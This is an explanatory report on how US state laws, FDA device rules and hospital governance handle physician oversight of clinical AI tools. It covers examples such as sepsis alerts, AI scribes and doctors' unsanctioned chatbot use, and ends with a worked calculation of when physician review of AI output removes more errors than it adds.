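Texas Senate Bill 1188, which took effect in September 2025, allows health care practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment from a patient's record only if they review "all records created with artificial intelligence" to the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records, act within the scope of their licence and break no other law. They must also tell patients that they are using AI. Civil penalties range from $5,000 for a negligent violation to $250,000 for knowingly exploiting protected health information for financial gain, and a licensing agency can discipline repeat offenders.

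The Texas law requires the practitioner to review records, but not to approve a decision before it takes effect. A doctor could arguably comply by reading the AI's note that evening, after the patient had gone home with the treatment. The duty is also not limited to physicians, because the law uses the broader term "health care practitioner."

Illinois went furthest, though only for therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act of August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, communicate therapeutically with clients, or produce treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional". The state's professional regulator can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The ban covers corporations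 as well as individuals, so the regulator can penalise a company even when no licensed professional is involved.

The Illinois statute comes closest to an enforceable requirement for prior approval, but it is not physician-centred. Its definition of a licensed professional includes psychologists, social workers, counsellors and others but excludes physicians, whom Illinois regulates under a separate act. A psychiatrist who uses AI to draft a treatment plan therefore has no duty under this statute to review it.

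None of the three laws seems to have led to a well-publicised penalty for missing or careless review. Such a case would be hard to build, since a signature looks the same whether or not the signer read the text. In an earlier case, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies in September 2024 over the company's claims about the accuracy of its software, which summarised patients' records in several Texas hospitals. That case was easier to build because it relied on the law against deceptive trade practices, so the attorney general had only to compare the advertising with the product.

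Georgia sometimes appears on lists of states with such a law, apparently by mistake. The analysis on JD Supra described House Bill 887 as enacted in 2024, but the bill appears never to have passed. It would have barred care decisions based solely on AI results and required "meaningful review" of the output. It would also have required the state's medical board to write disciplinary standards for doctors who did not meet these requirements. Most review laws lack that last provision, which would have made the board define adequate review before its first case.

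Differences between state rules are a burden for anyone who works across state lines. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group that develops standards, told Tanner that hospitals should expect a patchwork of rules for the next year or two. Horowitz (2026), in *States are writing their own playbook*, found that states differ in their approaches to chatbot disclosures, mental health and ambient scribes, which listen to an appointment and draft the doctor's note. A telehealth company with patients in 20 states may find it most practical to follow the strictest rule everywhere or stay out of the strictest states.

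### Proposals to let AI prescribe

Some legislators and policy groups want to change the licensing rules instead. The main bill in Congress is the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025. It would amend the federal drug law so that an AI system could count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe. The system would need authority to prescribe from the state involved, as well as FDA approval, clearance or authorisation.

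The bill would remove a federal obstacle to prescribing by AI, but no AI system could prescribe under it until a state passed a law allowing it. This makes the bill less radical than its opponents sometimes suggest. It also seems to have stalled in committee, as did a version from 2023. The bill is important because it shows that state law, as well as federal law, stands in the way of AI prescribing.

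The Cicero Institute's model bill for an AI "provider", which Tyroch's resolution cites as the AI Medical Services Act, addresses state law. A state that adopted such a law might supply the authority H.R. 238 requires, though neither bill depends on the other for its political appeal.

That appeal rests on access. A patient whose blood pressure has been steady for years may wait weeks for an appointment to renew a prescription, and in areas short of doctors may run out of medicine in the meantime. Pharmacists can't usually help, because a renewal, unlike a refill, needs a prescriber's authorisation. If the realistic alternative is no renewal, requiring a doctor doesn't protect the patient. Anderson, who considers renewals a fairly low-risk use, nonetheless told Tanner that an abnormal laboratory value might call for a different dose. Software could check for that too, if someone had ordered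 the test and the result had reached the right record.

In a separate proposal in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Eric Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues suggested that AI should go through something like clinical licensure, beginning with rigorous preparation before release. Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026) reposts an account of it. The idea is attractive because medicine already has a method for trusting clinicians when nobody can inspect every decision they make. It tests a sample of what they know, observes their work, and gradually gives them more freedom.

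The analogy weakens after the licence is granted, because a company can replace the model in a licensed product overnight, while a doctor changes little from one month to the next. Discipline would also affect more people. When a board suspends a doctor, a few hundred or a few thousand patients need someone else, but suspending one AI licence could cut off every patient in the state who uses the product. A regulator might hesitate to do that even with good cause. However, a software correction could reach all those patients just as quickly, which is faster than any board has been able to correct doctors' practice.

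AMA delegates have ruled out licensing AI as a physician, but that leaves open whether a state could create a lesser category of licence, with a short list of drugs and mandatory referral for anything unusual. States already license nurses, pharmacists and physician assistants to do some of what doctors do, and the AMA has lost a fair number of disputes over how much those professions may do.

### Federal attempts to override the states

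All of this depends on states remaining free to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Robeznieks reported that Shannon Curtis, the AMA's assistant director for federal affairs, told a webinar the association was "very, very concerned" because the federal government had been so slow to write its own health AI rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium, and the final act did not contain it.

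The House version spared generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable systems, and later proposals may copy its wording. A licensing statute that forbids anyone to prescribe without a licence might well have remained in force, while a law written for AI, such as the Illinois therapy act, would have been more likely to be overridden. Physicians who want rules that would survive a federal override may therefore do better to rely on the existing definition of medical practice than on a new AI statute.

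President Trump then tried by executive order. Order 14365, issued in December 2025, directs the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, tells the Commerce Department to identify laws it considers onerous, and ties some federal broadband money to the states' conduct. An executive order can instruct federal agencies but cannot repeal a state statute, so a hospital in Texas or Illinois must still obey state law unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. Tanner reported in November 2026 that there was still no comprehensive federal framework, and the 33 laws that governors signed in 2026 suggest that the order has not deterred many of them.

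### When decision support becomes a device

The FDA's authority begins with a different question, which is whether a piece of software is a medical device. Congress exempted some clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, a function must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from an instrument such as a heart monitor.
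2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

IDx-DR, the eye-screening program, fails the first condition because it analyses photographs of the retina. A chatbot that advises patients fails the third because its user is not a health professional. A program could meet all four conditions if it reads the diabetic woman's record, lists the drugs that current guidelines recommend for her and shows the doctor the evidence for each.

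In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the test. Its 2022 guidance had treated software that gave a single specific recommendation, rather than a list of options, as a device. Under the revised guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other conditions. A later administration could reverse this enforcement decision without going to Congress. The agency remains wary of software for urgent decisions, where a doctor has no time to examine the reasoning.

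The change makes more depend on the doctor. A doctor offered three treatments has to think at least a little to choose one, but can accept a single recommendation with a click. Congress let some software avoid FDA review because a clinician would be able to review its output instead. Yet the fourth condition for this exemption concerns how the maker intends the product to work. A doctor who never opens the explanation therefore breaks no device law, and users rushing through the output does not make the software a device.

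### Why clearance does not settle supervision

When software is a device, the FDA evaluates whether it is safe and effective for its intended use. The agency's permission to sell a device does not determine who must supervise it in a particular clinic. Federal law bars the agency from interfering with a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device to a patient. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in medical regulation, reported that some members of an FDA advisory panel on generative AI questioned whether the agency should get involved at all, since it does not regulate the practice of medicine.

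The FDA can limit a device to prescription use, as it did with IDx-DR. The federal rule on prescription devices covers those that are safe only under the supervision of a practitioner "licensed by law to direct the use of such device", and state law determines who qualifies. In a state that allows nurse practitioners to order such a device on their own, a nurse practitioner's order satisfies the federal restriction without any physician. Once a qualified practitioner has ordered the device, the rule does little to regulate how closely that person follows the results.

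Federal device law generally stops states from adding their own requirements to a device, but the FDA's regulations exempt state licensing and other requirements about the practice of medicine and related professions. A company therefore can't rely on clearance to shield its product from state rules about human review. A state probably couldn't make a manufacturer redesign a cleared program, but it could still require doctors to look at the images themselves before acting on the program's findings.

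Federal device rules may allow a tool to be sold even though state licensing law prohibits using it as its maker advertises. A doctor could also face medical board proceedings for using a tool that the device rules don't cover. It is unsettled whether an autonomous prescribing system is a device and whether licensing law allows its use. Public Citizen and its co-signers cite legal scholars who think such systems are probably devices, and they ask medical boards to coordinate with federal regulators.

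### Testing software somewhat like a doctor

The FDA has traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. A generative AI model that can answer any question in any wording has too many possible inputs and outputs for this method, as the agency acknowledged in passages quoted by RAPS (2026). In a discussion paper released in August 2026, the agency suggested a competency-based approach "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed" (quoted in Axios, *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026).

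Under the FDA's suggested model, assessment before sale would have two parts. The first would resemble a board exam, with the maker testing the product's clinical knowledge, analytic ability, communication, performance across different populations and safety behaviour, which includes recognising a dangerous situation and passing it to a human. The second would confirm the results in clinical conditions. Some products might need only a limited review of old cases, while others might need a shadow deployment, in which the software runs alongside real care. DHInsights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) adds that the agency suggested monitoring products after launch and possibly repeating the exam, because performance can drift as patients, data or the underlying model change.

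To set a passing standard, the FDA proposes comparing many products with a panel of qualified clinicians or with the median clinician in practice, and asks whether the reference should be a generalist or a specialist. That choice could decide whether a product passes. A tool for skin conditions might do better than the median family doctor but worse than the median dermatologist, and whether it helps a patient depends on which of them the patient could otherwise have seen.

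An average error rate can also hide errors concentrated in one group. If doctors miss five cancers in every hundred, spread across all kinds of patients, and a program misses four, all in people with dark skin, the program has the lower error rate but is still unacceptable. The agency's interest in how tools perform across populations would help catch this, but only if the test set contains enough patients from each group.

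The most important idea for physician oversight is that the agency would assess either the clinician and device as a team or the device alone, depending on the intended use. A maker selling an autonomous product would have to show that it worked autonomously. That is a fair demand, and stricter than assuming that a supervising doctor will catch the mistakes. Given good enough evidence, the FDA could also permit a product whose output needs no physician's approval, as it did with IDx-DR in 2018.

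The agency also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product is sold in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This resembles the choice between prior approval and retrospective review by a clinician, except that here the regulator does the checking. Earlier access could help patients who have no good alternative, but the monitoring would have to detect problems quickly, and someone would have to be willing to withdraw a product that doctors and patients depended on.

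None of this is policy yet. According to MedTech Dive, in September 2026 no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance came only years later. If generative AI follows the same path, formal rules could take months or years. Covington also notes that the agency did not explain which generative AI functions count as devices, or how its risk grid would map onto the three existing device classes. Developers can therefore learn roughly how the FDA might review a product, but not whether the product needs review.

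The FDA received hundreds of comments, Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported the paper's two-axis risk grid but warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products and drive investment elsewhere. It also asked the agency to exclude from the scheme any software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device, a boundary the paper leaves vague.

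In October 2026 the American Medical Association called for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation. The business lobby agrees with that general principle but might disagree with some of the AMA's standing policies, which Tyroch reprints. In them, the AMA bases risk on the conditions in which people use a tool as well as its level of automation, rejects voluntary compliance as insufficient, and calls for specialty societies to set the standards for AI in their own fields. A cardiology society that wrote the exam for cardiology software would have considerable influence over whether that software ever worked unsupervised.

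Even if the FDA accepted all of those points, it could not require that AI be used under the treating physician's direction, as the AMA's delegates asked in June. It could refuse to clear a product for autonomous use, or restrict its sale to orders from licensed practitioners. The states would still decide whether those practitioners had to be physicians and how closely they had to supervise the product.

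## How hospitals put physician oversight into practice

Device clearance and state licensing law leave hospitals to decide much of how the AI tools they install are supervised. A hospital's managers and doctors decide who sees a tool's output, whether anyone has to sign it and who can switch the tool off. They can give physicians more control than any law yet requires, or almost none.

### A sepsis alert, from request to withdrawal

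Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Many hospitals therefore run software that continually recalculates a risk score from the vital signs and laboratory results in a patient's electronic record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Suppose an emergency physician asks for such an alert at a hospital that doesn't have one.

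Under the governance toolkit that the AMA published in 2025 with the consultancy Manatt Health, the physician would begin with an intake form. According to Henry (2025), in *Right processes, people are critical to health AI implementation*, the form typically covers who is sponsoring the project, what problem the tool would solve, what resources it needs, and where the vendor's data come from. If the first review goes well, the sponsor prepares a fuller proposal, which must include evidence that the tool works in real clinical conditions, as well as financial, legal and safety assessments.

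An intake form covers only the tools that somebody requests. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that, of the hospitals using software that classifies patients or gives them risk scores in 2024, 80 per cent got at least some of it from the company that makes their electronic record. Such a company can add a sepsis score in a routine update, and an IT manager may be able to turn it on without a sponsor or a physician's opinion, so the committee may never find out. Davis (2026), in *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, cites a 2025 survey by CHIME, an association of health IT executives, and the risk-management company Censinet. It found that 84 per cent of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee, but only 10 per cent kept an automated inventory of their AI tools.

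If the request does reach a committee, physicians may be a minority there. In 2025 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, the industry group that Brian Anderson heads, issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It says that those in charge of AI should include someone with expertise in technology, but it lists clinical expertise only among what the team "could include". A hospital could follow that wording and have no doctor on the committee. Yet in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 55 per cent of physicians wanted to be consulted about adopting AI in their practice and another 30 per cent wanted to be responsible for it.

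For a sepsis alert, the committee should ask how many cases the software finds before the staff do, how many false alarms it raises for each of those cases, and whether the vendor tested it on patients like the hospital's own. But the committee may not have time to ask. *Project Management and AI Portfolio Governance*, a chapter from Davis's book, warns that proposals at a mid-sized academic medical centre can easily outnumber those a committee can evaluate. An overloaded committee will be tempted to approve anything that looks administrative without close review, including a scheduling program that may affect which patients wait longest.

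Lawyers and purchasing staff usually negotiate the contract, and few of the doctors who will use the alert see it. Yet its terms limit what those doctors can do later. If the contract lets the vendor update the model without notice, the version that the committee approved could be replaced within months. The joint guidance advises hospitals to ask how the vendor tested the tool and checked it for bias, and to settle who will monitor it. It also recommends a right to audit the vendor, though only for compliance with the agreement on patient data. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that purchasing decisions also cover software versions, the vendor's update policy and who is responsible after an adverse event.

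The next step is local testing. The hospital can run the software on real patients for a few weeks without showing anyone the scores, then compare them with what happened. This can reveal errors that a sales presentation would not. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan reported in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on a sepsis model from Epic that hundreds of hospitals were using. They checked it against about 38,000 hospital stays. At the threshold they examined, the model missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases and raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays. Only about one alert in eight involved a patient with sepsis. Epic has since revised the model.

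Physicians should be involved in such a test, even though data analysts can run it without them. Doctors disagree about when sepsis begins, and the definition affects how early the software appears to catch it. Choosing the alert threshold also takes clinical judgement, because a lower threshold finds more cases but sets off more false alarms, and someone has to decide how many a ward can tolerate.

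A tool can also pass its test and then run on the wrong patients. Margaret Lozovatsky, a paediatrician who is now the AMA's chief medical information officer, told Henry about a six-month-old with a respiratory virus who needed only a couple of days of oxygen. Her hospital's new mortality tool put the baby's risk of death at 85 per cent. Nobody had tested the tool on children, and the hospital had forgotten to limit the display to adults. She recognised the error at once, but a less experienced doctor might have started treatment that the baby didn't need.

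### Who signs, and when

A hospital's most important decisions about clinician control may be how it configures the electronic record. It can show a sepsis score in a column beside each patient's name, without an alert. It can interrupt the doctor with an alert that won't close until the doctor orders treatment or gives a reason for declining. It can also send the alert to a nurse, who takes blood for testing under a standing order before any doctor has seen the patient.

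With the nurse's standing order, the software's output takes effect without prior approval. Medicare's rules for hospitals allow this if the medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders approve the standing order together and review it regularly. A practitioner responsible for the patient must also sign promptly in the record, but by then the blood may already be in the laboratory. The treating physician has only confirmed a test that physicians as a group directed. The AMA's phrase "at the direction of the treating physician" therefore doesn't quite fit this arrangement, although taking blood early is low-risk and probably good care.

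Note-drafting assistants, or AI scribes, raise the opposite problem, because doctors must sign each note but may not review it properly. The record system can keep a visit open until the doctor signs, but it can't make the doctor read the note. If it also allows batch signing, a doctor can turn 20 drafts into legal records in a few seconds. A hospital that took the AMA's demand for "final review" seriously could disable batch signing for AI drafts and require doctors to open each one. That would use up some of the time the assistant was supposed to save, and doctors might still miss mistakes in the drafts they open.

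Analysts can change many of these settings quickly. Moving the sepsis alert from doctors to nurses, or raising its threshold because ward staff complain about too many alerts, changes who controls the tool as much as the original approval did. Unless the hospital requires the committee to review such changes, physicians may learn of them only when they stop receiving alerts.

Staff also need to know the score's limits. It might rise partly because a doctor has already ordered antibiotics, and that part of the rise reflects the doctor's own suspicion, not new evidence. The joint guidance recommends training for each role on how to use a tool and on its limits. The AMA's survey suggests that many doctors have had little AI training. About 27 per cent reported none from any source, and only 11 per cent of the rest had received "a lot".

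Once the alert is live, hospitals should, under the guidance, check it more often the more directly it affects decisions about patients. The American Medical Association advises monitoring every AI tool, whatever its level of risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends tracking results by subgroup, because a good average can hide errors in one group of patients. It also recommends tracking how often clinicians override the tool. If doctors dismiss 95 per cent of sepsis alerts, either the alerts are bad or the doctors have stopped reading them. A dashboard can't show which, so someone has to read a sample of the cases.

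Withdrawing a tool from use gets the least attention. The guidance recommends a process for reporting errors to leaders and vendors but doesn't specify who may switch a tool off. The gastroenterology review does call for hospitals to be able to suspend a system or return to an earlier version when safety problems appear. A doctor who notices overnight that the sepsis alert has stopped firing for the whole ward needs somebody to call. The hospital should name that person before launch, decide what level of failure justifies switching the tool off, and make sure staff can still screen for sepsis without it.

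### Voluntary guidance and Medicare's rules

The AMA's AI governance toolkit is voluntary for hospitals. Its eight steps begin with commitment from the chief executive and the board, move through a working group, an inventory of current AI and written policies, and end with monitoring and preparing staff, according to Henry (2025) in *8 steps to position your health system for AI success*. The toolkit includes worksheets, sample forms and a model policy, and doctors can earn continuing education credit for completing it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*.

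The toolkit is also less strict than the AMA's policy. *How to develop AI policies that work for your organization's needs* (Henry, 2025) lists the minimum that a hospital's AI policy should contain, including permitted and prohibited uses, approval processes, accountability and training. The list doesn't include a physician's final review of AI-written content, which the House of Delegates adopted as policy in 2024. A hospital could add this review under its rules for approved tools, but it could also adopt the AMA's minimum without it.

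The joint guidance covers seven areas, from committees and data security to bias and the confidential reporting of safety problems. Lawyers at the firm Fenwick describe it as non-binding (Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). The Joint Commission and CHAI had promised a certification to follow, and the Joint Commission launched one in June 2026. This too is voluntary, and Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* notes that it doesn't certify individual products. A certificate therefore shows that a hospital has a process for overseeing AI, but not that a particular tool, such as its sepsis alert, works. Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey health system, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate.

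The Joint Commission's involvement makes the programme seem more official than it is. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and disabled people, pays only hospitals that meet its conditions of participation. A hospital can show that it meets them through a state inspection or through accreditation by an approved body, usually the Joint Commission. Few hospitals could survive without Medicare's money, so they have a strong reason to seek ordinary accreditation even though it is formally voluntary. Medicare payment does not depend on the AI certificate. A hospital can decline the certificate and remain accredited, and, according to MedWrench's *Joint Commission Releases Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Certification*, hospitals without Joint Commission accreditation can apply for it.

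Medicare's conditions don't appear to set any test specifically for AI, but some of their general duties cover it. The hospital's governing body is responsible for services that contractors provide. The hospital must have a quality programme to track adverse events and learn from them, and whoever is responsible for an entry in a patient's record must authenticate it. If a faulty alert repeatedly delayed treatment and managers ignored the reports, inspectors could cite the hospital for a failing quality programme. They would have a much weaker case if the hospital had skipped local testing but no patient had been harmed. The federal civil rights rule on clinical algorithms comes closer to requiring checks before a tool harms anyone, but it concerns discrimination, so a sepsis alert that performed equally badly for all patients would not obviously break it.

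### The reach of medical staff bylaws

Medicare requires each hospital to have an organised medical staff with its own bylaws, which gives physicians a source of power that managers can't simply ignore. Through credentialing, the medical staff checks a doctor's licence, training and record. It then recommends privileges, which are permissions to do particular kinds of work in that hospital, and the governing body grants them.

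Bylaws and the rules under them could require training before doctors use an AI tool, much as hospitals require it before a surgeon operates with a robot. They could also require doctors to review each AI-drafted note, or require any tool that affects treatment to go before a physicians' committee. If a doctor signed hundreds of drafts unread, colleagues could investigate through peer review and recommend limits on the doctor's privileges. Those limits are a more immediate threat than discipline by a state medical board, which may take months or years to act.

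These powers apply only to the medical staff. Bylaws can't bind a vendor, and they have little authority over the analyst who sets the alert's threshold or over nurses who work under the hospital's employment rules. They also don't normally govern a doctor's work in a private office. The governing body must approve the bylaws, so it can refuse a clause that would give physicians a veto over purchases.

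Hospitals can't credential the software itself either. A radiologist who reads a hospital's scans from another state needs privileges at that hospital, even if it relies on another institution's check of the radiologist's record, but a program that reads the same scans does not. The medical staff would routinely examine the radiologist's training and past performance, but it sees the program's record only if the committee or the contract provides for that.

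### How many hospitals test their tools

The best figures come from a federally funded survey that about 2,250 hospitals answered between April and September 2024, a response rate of 51 per cent. Chang and colleagues found that 71 per cent of hospitals used predictive AI in their electronic records, up from 66 per cent a year earlier. Of the hospitals using it, 82 per cent had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on their own data, 74 per cent had tested for bias, and 79 per cent had monitored or evaluated models after launch.

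Fewer hospitals did this for all or most of their models (71 per cent for accuracy, 57 per cent for bias and 58 per cent for monitoring). Most of the hospitals that did not report any testing said they didn't know whether they had done any. The person answering was typically the chief information officer, who should be the person most likely to know.

Two-thirds of the hospitals had a committee or task force specifically for predictive models, and three-quarters held more than one person or group accountable for evaluating them. Shared accountability can bring in more expertise, but it can also lead everyone to assume that someone else has checked. The survey didn't cover how good the evaluations were, whether physicians took part, or generative tools such as note-drafting assistants.

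Hospitals in a larger system do much better than independent ones. The table's last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI and appear to count those that checked all or most of their models. Critical access hospitals are very small, mostly remote hospitals with a special Medicare status.

| Type of hospital, 2024 | Uses predictive AI | Tests accuracy | Tests for bias | Monitors after launch |
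|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Not critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |

The gap between hospitals in health systems and independent hospitals is also growing. From 2023 to 2024, accuracy testing rose from 66 to 76 per cent among system members and fell from 44 to 41 per cent among independents.

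Money is part of the reason. Black Book Research, a market research firm, surveyed 182 hospital leaders in October and November 2025. Large systems planned to spend a median of 6.8 per cent of their 2026 IT quality or safety budgets on AI governance, compared with 2.3 per cent for small hospitals (Advisory Board, 2025). Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* (2025) reports that only 22 per cent of hospitals were highly confident they could give regulators or payers a complete, auditable explanation of their AI within 30 days.

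Many rural hospitals also lack the patient volume to adapt or maintain AI models, according to the American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide* (2026), and money alone wouldn't solve that problem. Suppose a small hospital sees 30 sepsis cases in a year and its alert catches 24 of them. The observed rate is 80 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 90 per cent. If only four of those patients were Black, the hospital could learn almost nothing about racial bias. It would need to pool its data with similar hospitals or rely on somebody else's tests.

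Hospitals can adapt an existing AI policy instead of writing their own. The Kansas Health Institute's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026) accompanies a ready-made policy that sorts uses by risk and suits hospitals of any size. A small hospital can also ask good questions about AI without a data science team. Batchelder and Dale (2026), in a sponsored article for hospital trustees, describe how North Country Hospital, a critical access hospital in Vermont, sent questions about an AI scribe to its ethics committee. The committee advised telling patients about the scribe and getting their consent. It also recommended setting up a separate group to govern AI, which the hospital did.

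Better testing doesn't necessarily give local physicians more control. A large system can afford data scientists, but its central committee may choose one sepsis alert for 20 hospitals, and a doctor in the smallest may have no say in the threshold. At a 25-bed hospital, a doctor might well know the person who can switch the alert off.

### Tools on a doctor's own phone

All of these controls assume that the hospital supplied the tool. Increasingly, doctors can supply their own.

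The AMA surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February 2026. Its best-known result is that 81 per cent reported "any awareness or use" of AI in their practice, a total that combines 72 per cent who used at least one kind of AI tool with 9 per cent who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The survey report's summary nevertheless says that over 80 per cent "currently use AI", and the Joint Commission's president, Jonathan Perlin, gave much the same figure when he launched the certification. Even 72 per cent is a large increase from 48 per cent in 2024 and 38 per cent in 2023, although the AMA has since lengthened its list of uses and changed the question slightly.

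The most common use of AI was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39 per cent, while 28 per cent used it for billing codes, charts or visit notes, and 17 per cent for help with diagnosis. Drafting notes generally requires a connection to the hospital's systems, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about research or a diagnosis on any phone.

Nobody has a good measure of how much of this use involves tools that the hospital or practice hasn't approved. The most direct figure comes from Wolters Kluwer's *Shadow AI*, an online survey of 518 health professionals and administrators in December 2025. About 17 per cent admitted using an unauthorised AI tool at work, and another 40 per cent had come across one but not used it. *Shadow AI goes ‘mainstream’ in healthcare*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports a Black Book survey from the same month, in which 58 per cent of front-line staff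 said they had used a generic tool such as ChatGPT for work in the past month.

The first figure is probably too low, since people tend to under-report breaking rules. The second comes from only 136 staff and is probably too high as a measure of unsanctioned use, because some hospitals have approved versions of these tools. Wolters Kluwer also sells an AI tool for clinicians and would gain if hospitals replaced free chatbots with paid products. Unsanctioned use seems to be common, but any precise percentage would be a guess.

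The reasons for unauthorised use are fairly mundane. Almost half of those who admitted it in the Wolters Kluwer survey wanted to work faster, and about a third said their employer had no approved tool or the approved one lacked what they needed. Petersson, Irgang and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, found similar motives in written answers from 357 physicians surveyed in late 2023 and early 2024. Doctors used ChatGPT on private devices for paperwork and consulted it like a colleague about rare cases and possible diagnoses. The researchers discovered this use, which they hadn't set out to study, while reading the answers. Because they surveyed only doctors who already used AI, their results can't show how common unauthorised use is.

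Many doctors may not know that they are breaking a rule. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll for Wolters Kluwer, only 21 per cent of 203 physicians knew of a published policy on generative AI at their organisation, according to TechTarget's *GenAI governance falling behind rapid provider adoption*. In the December survey, only 9 per cent of clinicians had helped develop or review their employer's AI policies, compared with 30 per cent of administrators.

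A hospital committee controls an AI tool through its contract, its log-in and its connection to the patient's record. A doctor can use a free chatbot on a phone without any of these. The hospital can block the website on its own computers and wireless network, but the doctor can still reach it over the phone's mobile connection. The patient's record doesn't show that the chatbot was used, because the doctor reads the answer, decides and types an order that looks like any other physician's order.

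Hospitals usually forbid staff to enter patients' health information into public AI tools, as the AMA's toolkit recommends. The ban protects privacy, and a doctor who pastes a patient's chart into a public chatbot may well break federal privacy law. But a doctor can still ask what might cause fever and a new heart murmur in a 58-year-old man, because the question doesn't identify anyone. The answer may affect treatment more than anything in the approved tools.

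Some hospitals offer their own, safer chatbot. Boston Children's Hospital launched one in late 2023 that keeps patient data inside its protected systems and logs every conversation. Rader, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Utilization of a HIPAA-compliant large language model chatbot*, followed it for 14 months. Of about 15,800 employees, 2,149 asked for access, and a third of those never logged in. About 7 per cent of employees ever used it. The most common reason for not using it was lack of time to explore it, and some people said they already had another AI tool. The chatbot received new models several months after their public release, and its monthly usage limits made some users anxious. The study didn't measure whether the chatbot reduced unsanctioned AI use.

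Two of the researchers, Rader and Brownstein, returned to the problem in *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility* (October 2026). They argue that hospitals need to approve good tools faster and involve clinicians and patients openly in the process, but admit that even well-resourced hospitals can't keep up with the pace of new tools. Some developers now check a doctor's credentials before opening an account, but this means the company decides who gets access, and the hospital still doesn't know the doctor is using the tool.

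Unsanctioned use is awkward for the AMA's position because the doctor with the phone is, in one sense, fully in control. The doctor chose the tool, read the answer and decided what to do with it. But the doctor did so without anything the hospital was supposed to add, including the local test that might have shown that the tool was often wrong. Doctors seem uneasy about using outside tools, at least when it comes to privacy. In the AMA's survey, 71 per cent were worried about patient privacy with tools from outside their institution, compared with 42 per cent for the tools it provided.

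## Whether physicians who review AI output catch its errors

Rules that require physicians to check AI output are based on the belief that checking removes errors, but physicians can also introduce errors by changing correct answers. As a tool becomes more accurate, they have fewer errors to catch and more correct answers that they might wrongly change. Review that reduces errors with a poor tool could therefore increase them with a very good one.

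### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose, for illustration, that a physician fixes 60 per cent of a tool's errors and wrongly changes 1 per cent of its correct outputs. If the tool errs in 50 of 1,000 cases, the physician fixes 30 errors but wrongly changes about ten of the 950 correct outputs, so review reduces the number of errors from 50 to about 30. If a better tool errs in only ten of 1,000 cases, the same physician fixes six errors but again wrongly changes about ten correct outputs, so review raises the number of errors from ten to about 14.

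| Tool's errors per 1,000 cases | Physician fixes | Physician leaves | Physician adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 9.5 | 29.5 |
| 16 | 9.6 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 9.9 | 13.9 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 10 | 10.4 |

In general, review reduces errors only when

*error rate × share of errors fixed > correct rate × share of correct outputs wrongly changed.*

With these figures, the two sides balance when the tool makes about 16 errors per 1,000 cases.

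The calculation assumes that the physician fixes and adds errors at the same rates as the tool improves, which is doubtful. Someone who finds an error every morning probably reads more carefully than someone who finds one a month, and a better tool's remaining errors may be harder to spot. The calculation also treats all errors as equally harmful. With ten errors per 1,000, review would still do more good than harm if the six errors fixed were missed heart attacks and the ten added were unnecessary blood tests. It also assumes that the physician reviews every case with the same care, when concentrating on the doubtful ones might work better.

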